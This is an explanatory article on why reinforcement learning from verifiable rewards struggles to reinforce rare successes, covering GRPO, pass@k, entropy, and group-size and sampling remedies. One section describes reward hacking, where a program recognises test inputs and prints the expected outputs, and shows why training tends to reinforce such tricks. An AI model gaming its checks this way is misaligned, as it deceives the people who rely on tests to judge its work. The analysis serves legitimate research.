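# Exploration limits in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

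## What is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training a language model on problems whose results a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, where the program compares a final answer with the known one, and for programming, where it runs the code against tests. The method doesn't require worked solutions from people, but the model must sometimes succeed by itself, because the algorithm has no other successes to reinforce. Researchers disagree about how far this dependence limits what a model can learn.

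In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier method, a second neural network called the reward model scores each response by predicting what people would prefer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced that network with a checking function, kept the rest of the objective and called the result RLVR. Their gains were modest. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%. Two months later, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported a much larger gain in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model, and the average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By late 2026 reinforcement learning is a main stage in building the strongest models. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),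 the safety document for its flagship model, that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, though it does not specify there how it computes the rewards. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning alongside pre-training and alignment among the "big bets" behind the model.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

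$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts probability to the highest-scoring token, giving 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax by itself never rules out a token completely.

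The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. In reinforcement learning a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model fits this description, with the prompt and the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. One complete response, including both the reasoning and the answer, is a trajectory, or rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

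$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it.

### One training step on one problem

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and much of the research since has used the same algorithm. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, which is 400.

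The current policy first writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs. In some, it finds the sum of the first 20 odd numbers using the rule that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. In others, it pairs 1 with 39, 3 with 37 and so on, and counts ten pairs of 40. In several, it adds the numbers one by one and makes a mistake, and in one it adds all the whole numbers up to 20 instead and gets 210.

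The verifier then extracts the final answer from a specified place, such as a box at the end, and compares it with 400. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek-AI also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. They did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models for high scores during long training runs.

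Next, the algorithm compares each response with its group. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the algorithm doesn't favour any response over the others.

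Finally, the algorithm updates the network's weights to raise the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The objective limits this change in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion from its value at sampling time. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. In the R1-Zero run, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point over a long run.

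Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO that Lambert and colleagues used, estimates a response's expected score with a separate value network, typically as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced this network with the average score of the sampled group, although a learned reward model still did the scoring at that stage. Removing the value network saves roughly half of the memory and computation of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

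In this loop, the model generates all the responses it is trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train a model to imitate responses from people or another model, and those responses can contain steps that the model being trained would never have produced. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates with 512 responses each (16 for each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million responses in total. People supplied only the questions and the means of checking the answers. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 responses at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the model trained on responses from a slightly earlier version of itself.

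Rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning before it, even though a response that makes mistakes and happens to end with 400 gets the same reward as a flawless derivation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave conditions for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assumed that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and that responses are sampled in a large group whose rewards are not all equal. If a fifth of the responses use sound reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer compared with 10% of the others, their formula gives sound responses an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. When every sampled response to a problem fails, the rewards are all equal, so the argument gives no reason to expect any improvement.

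### One trajectory against all successful ones

Talk of "the probability of a solution" can mean two very different numbers. Take a response of 1,000 tokens to which the model gave an average probability of 0.9 per token. (The average here is the geometric mean, the single value that gives the same product when multiplied by itself 1,000 times.) The probability of the whole response is

$$0.9^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-46}$$

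Nobody will ever sample that exact text twice. Yet the same model may solve the problem half the time, because a great many other responses also end in the right answer. Training depends on their combined probability, the success probability $s$:

$$s = \sum_{y \,:\, V(x,y)=1} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every response $y$ that the verifier $V$ accepts for the problem $x$. If each had a probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-46}$, it would take about $3 \times 10^{45}$ of them to bring $s$ to one half. Ordinary variation in wording can produce that many, since a response with about 150 places where two wordings would work equally well (such as "so" or "hence", or two terms in either order) has about that number of equivalent versions.

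Almost any individual long response is improbable, whether it is right or wrong. A probability of $10^{-46}$ for a particular proof therefore doesn't show that a model cannot learn it. Even when a model solves a problem on half its attempts, each individual solution can be that improbable.

Strategies are an intermediate level between a single trajectory and the whole set of successes. A strategy is a way of attacking the problem, and its probability is the total probability of all responses that follow it. Suppose the model uses the $n^2$ rule in 30% of its responses and gets 95% of those right. It adds the numbers one by one in 60% of responses and gets 30% of those right, and the remaining 10% never succeed. The success probability is then $s = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.465$. Now suppose that only one strategy works on a harder problem, and the model uses it once in ten million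 responses. Then $s$ is at most $10^{-7}$, and nearly every group of 16 responses will contain only failures. A strategy probability this low is an obstacle to training, even though a probability of $10^{-46}$ for a single trajectory is not.

### Measuring success with several attempts

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all successful responses, so researchers estimate $s$ by sampling. The chance that a single response passes is pass@1, which for one problem is just $s$. The chance that at least one of $k$ responses passes is pass@k. If the responses are independent and the policy stays fixed, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-s)^k$, and therefore

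$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems on which a single sample from the model Codex passed the tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For these probabilities, the formula gives the following chances with 16 samples, the size of an R1-Zero group, and with 100.

| Success probability (pass@1) | pass@16 | pass@100 |
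|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Nearly every GRPO group for the second problem would give the model something to learn from, compared with about one group in thirteen for the third.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and applying the formula for one problem to the average success probability gives misleading results. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in Chen and colleagues' test set with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had a success probability of 0.288, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. The problems still unsolved must have had success probabilities far below the average, and a good average score can hide such problems.

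Estimating pass@k also takes some care. Drawing exactly $k$ samples and noting whether any passed gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ that passed and computed

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no success. With one success in 200 samples, the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, since half of the possible selections include the successful sample. Putting the observed success rate of 0.005 into the simpler formula would give 0.39. The simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average.

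In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopted pass@k from programming to measure which problems a model can solve at all, and pointed out two weaknesses. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the chance of this grows with the number of samples. With an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A claim that a model can or cannot solve a problem therefore means little without a stated number of samples. A model's practical reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within that number.

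### Entropy, exploration and exploitation

Which responses turn up in a group depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which for the next token is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The three-token example above has an entropy of 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. Researchers also compute entropy over final answers, which can be low even when token entropy is high. For example, sixteen differently worded solutions that all end in 400 have an answer entropy of zero. A policy can also vary its wording while repeating a single strategy that does not work.

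Exploitation means choosing what has worked best so far, while exploration means trying responses that look less promising now but may turn out better. Chen and colleagues measured a form of this trade-off by testing a finished model with 679 million parameters at different temperatures. A temperature of 0.2 was best when the model had one attempt per problem, and 0.8 was best when it had 100, since more varied attempts help when a single success is enough. The same trade-off exists in training, where every group of responses has to contain some successes now and enough variety for better ones to appear later. DeepSeek-AI sampled at a temperature of 1 for R1-Zero, but went down to 0.7 in a later stage of training the full R1 model because higher settings produced incoherent text.

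In plain RLVR, the model explores only through random sampling. The reward depends on whether a response passes, not on whether it is new, so a promising new approach that goes wrong in its last line gets the same zero reward as a mistake the model has made many times.

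## Why is a rare success so seldom reinforced?

When a model explores only by random sampling, a rare success seldom appears in a group of samples, so on average it changes the model little. Both effects follow from the policy gradient, the formula that RLVR algorithms use to improve a policy.

### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. For a single problem, training aims to raise the success probability $s$, which depends on $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta s$ lists how fast $s$ would change with each weight, and a small step in its direction raises $s$ fastest. Since $s$ is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, its gradient is

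$$\nabla_\theta s = \sum_{y \,:\, V(x,y)=1} \nabla_\theta\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta s = \sum_{y \,:\, V(x,y)=1} \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, with wrong responses counted as zero, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that GRPO and several related algorithms differ from it mainly in how they weight the sampled responses.

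The factor $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. Supervised fine-tuning follows it at full strength for any supplied solution. Reinforcement learning implicitly weights it by $\pi(y \mid x)$ through sampling, because a response that is half as likely is sampled half as often. If one strategy solves a problem with a total probability of 0.01 and a more elegant one does so with a probability of $10^{-7}$, updates towards the first will outnumber updates towards the second by 100,000 to 1 over a long run.

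The contributions of all correct responses add up, so the tiny probability of each trajectory is not a problem here. The responses share the same network weights, so a training update towards one derivation with the $n^2$ rule also makes other wordings of it more likely.

### Waiting for a success

If each response passes with probability $s$, the first success takes $1/s$ responses on average. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a single rare trajectory, but training can use any success, so the relevant probability is $s$. The chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one success is pass@k with $k = G$, or roughly $Gs$ when $s$ is very small.

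| Success probability | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 512 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | practically all |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% (1 in 63) | 40% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0016% (1 in 62,500) | 0.05% (1 in about 1,950) |

These are averages, and the actual number varies randomly. After $1/s$ responses there is still a 37% chance of having seen no success, and it takes about $3/s$ responses to reduce that chance to 5%.

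A training run samples each problem too few times to reliably find a very rare success. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, describes an open training system that uses 17,000 mathematics problems and samples 16 responses to each of 512 problems per step. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports runs of 200 steps on the same problems. At 512 problems per step, each problem would come up about six times in such a run and receive 96 responses. A problem with a success probability of $s = 0.001$ per response would then have a 9% chance of producing at least one success, and one with $s = 10^{-6}$ would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run was much longer, with about 5.3 million responses over all its questions. If all of those responses had been to a single problem with $s = 10^{-6}$, they would have produced about five successes on average.

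Groups without a success contribute nothing, since equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that term can still move the weights, but only back towards the reference model. Scoring failures as −1, as *DAPO* does, makes no difference, because the group average is then −1 too.

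An all-failure group doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. If the success probability $s$ is 0.1, a group of 8 attempts will contain only failures 43% of the time. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Reinforce-Ada* but miscalculate the figure as 19%. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a sample of training problems before reinforcement learning. It solved 26.5% of them with one attempt and 81.3% with 256. They conclude that the signal is missing because too few samples are taken. Their numbers support this for most of the problems, but nearly a fifth remained unsolved after 256 attempts, and that many attempts can hardly distinguish a success probability of 0.001 from zero.

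### The slow start

Even an algorithm that knew the gradient exactly, with no sampling noise, would make slow progress from a low success probability. The simplest case is a policy that chooses between two outcomes, right and wrong. Its softmax depends only on the difference $z$ between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Gradient ascent on $p$ moves $z$ at a speed equal to this derivative, so $dz/dt = p(1-p)$. The success probability then changes at the speed

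$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The slope $p(1-p)$ enters twice, once because the score moves slowly and once because a change in the score has little effect on the probability. At $p = 0.001$ the speed is about one millionth. Integrating from a starting value $p_0$ to one half gives the time

$$t = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

When $p_0$ is small, the first term dominates, so learning takes about ten times as long if $p_0$ is ten times smaller. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same dynamics for small decision problems, with an extra factor of 2 because two parameters contribute to each score in their model. They contrast this with supervised learning towards a known right answer, where the slope $p(1-p)$ in the gradient becomes $1-p$ and the slow start disappears.

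The slow start and the wait for a success are the same delay, so adding them together would count it twice. In plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, only successes change the weights. Suppose each sampled success multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, starting from $p = 0.001$. The first success takes 1,000 responses on average, the second another 667 and the third another 444. Raising $p$ to one half takes 17 successes and about 3,000 responses. The first three successes account for 70% of those responses. The exact gradient smooths these long waits and sudden jumps into a gradual curve.

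With more than two outcomes, a more probable alternative can make the wait much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the policy started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it came close to the optimum within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it first moved toward an inferior action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Once a policy has put nearly all its probability on one choice, the gradient is too small to move it away quickly. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider this a significant practical problem. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes.

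Arora and colleagues also produced the effect in a maze. Their network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square that was much easier to find. Within a few updates, GRPO had trained it to retreat every time, and it no longer solved any mazes. Something similar can happen when answers are only marked right or wrong. A strategy that works on 40% of attempts receives an average reward of 0.4, and if it is common enough at the start, it can displace a rarer strategy that would always work.

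Problems can also compete with one another, because they share the network's weights. Schaul and colleagues analysed two tasks that pull a shared parameter in opposite directions. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the two success probabilities, and let $g_i = J_i(1-J_i)$ be the slope for each. The first probability then changes at the speed

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2)$$

If $J_1$ is 0.01 and $J_2$ is 0.3, the result is about −0.0019, so success on the first task becomes even rarer while the model learns the second. This example is deliberately unfavourable. Mathematics problems often need the same skills, so progress on one can help with another.

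Sampled updates are guaranteed to eventually converge to the best possible reward, at least in a simple setting. For a single repeated choice among a fixed set of actions, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the expected shortfall from the best possible reward is at most $C/t$ after $t$ steps. The constant $C$ grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If that probability is 0.001, this alone contributes a factor of a million. The theorem gives an upper bound on the delay and doesn't predict its actual length, but the bound clearly depends on the starting policy.

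### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The standard deviation by which GRPO divides is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in an infinitely large group. For a hard problem this number is small, so the division makes the update stronger. Davis and Recht show that GRPO with such a group no longer climbs $p$ itself. It climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the two-outcome model the speed becomes

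$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$$

and the time to reach one half grows only as $2/\sqrt{p_0}$. From a start of one in a million, that is 2,000 units of time instead of a million.

A real group cannot measure such low rates. With 16 responses, the lowest success rate above zero that can appear is 1 in 16, so a lone success always gets the same advantage:

$$\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}}} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

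It gets this value whether the true success probability is 0.01 or one in a billion. For a group of $G$ the value is $\sqrt{G-1}$, and Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives the same limit on the extra weight as $p$ approaches zero. When $p is small enough for the weight to be near this limit, the speed is again proportional to $p^2$ and the wait to $1/p$, though the wait is shorter by a factor of about 4 for groups of 16 and 23 for groups of 512. The following times to reach one half come from integrating their formula in the two-outcome model with a learning rate of 1.

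| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, infinite group | GRPO, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | about 270 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,027 | 2,000 | about 258,000 |

Comparing the columns shows that the standard deviation helps a great deal with moderately hard problems and much less with very hard ones. The times themselves are not forecasts for a language model, where many problems share the weights and the optimiser rescales the overall gradient.

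A more aggressive choice is to maximize $\log p$, which weights each problem by $1/p$ and removes the slow start almost entirely. An algorithm comes close to this if it averages the update over only the correct responses. If a group contains no correct responses, there is nothing to average, and Davis and Recht's version skips the update. To follow $\log p$ exactly, the algorithm would have to keep sampling each problem until a success appeared, which takes $1/p$ responses on average, so hard problems would need fewer updates but more samples.

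Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. The objectives all have the same optimum on a single problem, but with many problems they differ in how much priority they give the hard ones.

### Penalising failures

On a hard problem, a model could learn from its many failures instead of its rare successes. GRPO cannot do this when every attempt in a group fails, because it subtracts the group's average reward. An algorithm that doesn't subtract the average can give each failure a reward of −1 and lower its probability, but the probability this frees may not go to correct answers.

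Suppose a policy has three possible responses: A (wrong, probability 0.6), B (wrong, probability 0.399) and C (correct, probability 0.001). When the policy samples A, the algorithm penalises A by lowering its score. The update also raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so B's score rises 399 times as much as C's. B receives 99.96% of the probability that A loses, and C receives 0.04%. With a step size of 0.1, C's probability grows by less than 1%.

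If the policy samples B, the result is worse, because penalising this wrong answer makes the right answer, C, less likely. Most of B's lost probability goes to A, whose score rises so much that C's probability falls by 1.2%.

Averaged over the policy's samples, the gains and losses for C nearly cancel, leaving an increase on the order of $p^2$, exactly what rewarding only C would give. The rewards in the two schemes always differ by 1, and this constant doesn't affect the expected gradient because the probabilities always add up to 1. Penalties therefore produce many small updates instead of the few large ones that plain rewards produce, but they don't shorten the average wait.

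*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for how a single update changes the probabilities at a single choice of token. Lowering the probability of sampled wrong tokens always raises that of the correct ones, but only in proportion to the probability the correct ones already have. After a batch of failures, the scores of all unsampled tokens also rise, and if the most probable of these are wrong, the correct tokens can lose probability overall. Neither calculation accounts for similarity between responses. In a real network, penalizing one faulty derivation also makes similar ones less likely, which could help if they share the fault or hurt if they share a useful first half.

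### What larger groups buy

The most direct remedy is to sample more answers to each problem. Liu and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of 16 answers. They continued the training with groups of 512, using 128 problems per step instead of 512. The model's average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 in 174 hours on 64 GPUs. A comparison run that kept groups of 16 scored 62.0 after 134 hours, slightly below its earlier peak. Scores on a collection of logic puzzles followed the same pattern. In programming, the comparison run kept improving, but only from 52.0 to 52.7, while the run with groups of 512 reached 54.2.

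The share of samples from groups with both successes and failures rose from 41% to 62%. This is much less than the 32-fold increase in group size, partly because many of the easiest and hardest problems give all successes or all failures even with 512 attempts. The GPUs also generated twice as many samples per second with large groups. After equal training time of about 140 hours, pass@1 differed by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 individual results. The difference is statistically clear but small, and Liu and colleagues attribute its small size to the short continuation and the model's long earlier training. On a few benchmarks neither group size brought consistent gains, and the researchers suggest that 512 attempts may still be too few for some of the harder problems.

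Lee and colleagues found that larger groups are not always better in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model, with four group sizes and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Responses per problem | Average pass@1 | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.402 | – |
| 8 | 0.454 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 0.470 | 22.0 |
| 32 | 0.487 | 44.7 |
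| 64 | 0.451 | 87.6 |

Increasing the group from 8 to 32 responses used four times as many tokens and gained 3.3 points, but doubling it to 64 erased the gain. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of simply scaling up the group. Liu and colleagues kept their training stable by raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the two results may depend as much on such settings as on group size.

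Neither study changes the probability $s$ that a response to a hard problem succeeds, which is the same in a group of 16 as in a group of 512. A larger group makes it more likely that at least one response succeeds each time the problem comes up in training, but it requires more samples on every problem, including those that don't need them.

### Skipping or revisiting the empty groups

*DAPO* discards uniform groups. Its dynamic sampling draws more problems until the batch is full of groups that contain both successes and failures, so every group in an update has a non-zero gradient. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, and added dynamic sampling as the last of five changes to GRPO. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single change. Because they introduced the changes one after another, the gain from dynamic sampling might have been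 larger or smaller in a different order.

However, the filter alone does not give hard problems extra attempts. A problem that the model solves half the time enters the batch on almost every visit, while one with $s = 0.001$ enters on 1.6% of visits. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model can solve more easily, which makes good use of each update. Xiong and colleagues object that a model never learns to solve difficult problems if the algorithm keeps discarding them.

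Giving hard problems a larger weight in the gradient doesn't help when a group has no successes, because its estimated success rate is zero and there is nothing to weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* adds such a weight to *DAPO*, amplifying correct responses to hard problems that dynamic sampling has found. This strengthens the effect of each rare success on training, but the model still has to sample that success first.

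Xiong and colleagues instead give hard problems more samples. One version of their algorithm samples each problem until it has a set number of correct responses. Another estimates each problem's success rate $p$ from earlier visits and allots samples in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, between a minimum and a maximum. A prior keeps the estimate above zero, so a run of failures cannot permanently exclude a problem. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of samples. The gain comes from moving samples from easy problems to hard ones, which works as long as the hard ones need only dozens or hundreds of attempts. At $s = 10^{-6}$, a single success would take about a million responses, far beyond any practical maximum.

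### Shortcuts that pass the verifier

A verifier gives the same reward to a real solution and to a trick that passes its check, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Developers call the use of such tricks reward hacking, and the same arithmetic applies to it. If honest solutions to a hard programming task have a probability of 0.0001 and a trick has 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, and 99% of those successes are the trick. Training will then reinforce the trick, though it was rare at the start. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone learned some context-dependent hacks and could sometimes find new ones in unfamiliar environments. The post contrasts this with a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used the company's production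 coding environments together with synthetic document finetuning, a further stage of training on generated text. What a model learns before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. If earlier training raises a trick's probability from $10^{-6}$ to 0.001, the average wait for the trick to appear falls from 62,500 groups of 16 to 63.

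## How strict is the limit in theory?

Training is slow when the probability of success is one in a million, but it would be impossible if the probability were exactly zero, because no number of samples would contain a success. Some researchers have argued that RLVR can never take a model outside the support of its base model, which is the set of responses to which the base model gives a probability above zero.

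### Where the probability is really zero

A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so in the strict sense the model's support contains every response of finite length. The success probability $s$ is therefore above zero on any problem that has a correct response.

Probabilities of exactly zero come from the software that draws the tokens. A common setting called top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, and discards the rest. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. At that temperature, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03. The first two add up to 0.97, so the software never draws the third, and a solution that needs it at that point cannot appear, however many samples are taken. A length limit, 32,000 tokens in the same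 tests, also excludes longer solutions.

A response that has zero probability because of a sampling cut-off may not be excluded permanently. If training uses the same cut-off, the response is never sampled while it is excluded, but updates on other responses change the shared weights and can raise the missing token's probability above the cut-off.

In all other cases, the limit is practical and depends on how many samples are drawn from the model. Failures alone can only give an upper bound on the success probability $s$. After $n$ failures and no success, the 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. For 8,192 samples, Wu and colleagues put it at 0.00037, roughly 1 in 2,700. A problem that a model has failed 8,192 times may therefore still have a success probability of 1 in 3,000, in which case about 16% of groups of 512 samples would contain a success.

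### Two versions of *The Invisible Leash*

The first version of Wu and colleagues' paper contains a theorem that the trained model's support always lies within the base model's support. The proof goes step by step through training. The two supports are equal at the start. If a correct response has zero probability, the algorithm never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability stays at zero.

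That last step is valid for a table with a separate entry for each response, but not for a network whose responses share weights. The theorem also doesn't apply to any response under a plain softmax, because none starts with zero probability, as the first version acknowledges. According to a corollary, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as $k$ grows without limit. Under a softmax, both limits are 1 on every problem with a correct response, so the corollary doesn't distinguish the two models.

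To cover real models, the first version added a theorem about responses with small but positive probabilities. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the base model $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The correct responses with a probability above some threshold $\epsilon$, for example $10^{-4}$, form what the paper calls the empirical support. For a response below the threshold, and without a separate exploration term, the theorem limits the probability after the next update to

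$$e^{\beta}\left(\epsilon + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence allowed so far and $\beta$ sets how strongly the update favours rewarded responses. The first version concludes that rare responses stay negligible. But with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, $\beta = 1$ and a tight limit of $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.38. A response could go from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 3 without violating it.

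The definition also applies its threshold to each single response, and nearly every long response has a probability far below any usable threshold. A model that solves a problem half the time with long derivations would therefore have no empirical support on that problem, before or after training. The paper's experiments avoid this difficulty because they count the problems a model solves within a fixed number of samples.

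The current version of the paper drops the support theorem and defines access to a problem by the model's total probability of solving it. Its propositions describe an idealised update that reweights the base model's responses according to their reward. Such an update can bring new problems into practical reach and never removes any, which is almost the opposite of what the support theorem implied. The first version also had a theorem that every update lowers the entropy over responses, but the current version gives a counterexample. If a model has one right and one wrong response to a problem, and the probability of the right one rises from 10% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69.

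### The ideal solution under a KL penalty

The idealised update follows from the training objective itself. Suppose an algorithm could choose any distribution $\pi$ over the responses to one problem, free of the limits of the network and of sampling. With a reward $r(y)$ of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, it would maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

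Writing $r(y)$ as $\lambda \ln e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ merges the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}$$

The quantities $q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ add up to $Z = 1 - s + s\,e^{1/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the base model's success probability. Dividing them by $Z$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

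The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

This solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\lambda}/Z$, which is at least 1, and divides the probability of every wrong response by $Z$. The odds of success therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$.

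In the earlier problem of adding the first 20 odd numbers, the model succeeded with the $n^2$ rule on 28.5% of its attempts and by adding the numbers one by one on 18%. If the ideal solution doubles the overall success probability to 93%, these become 57% and 36%. The model becomes more reliable, but the $n^2$ rule still accounts for 61% of the correct answers, so the model's preference between the two strategies is unchanged.

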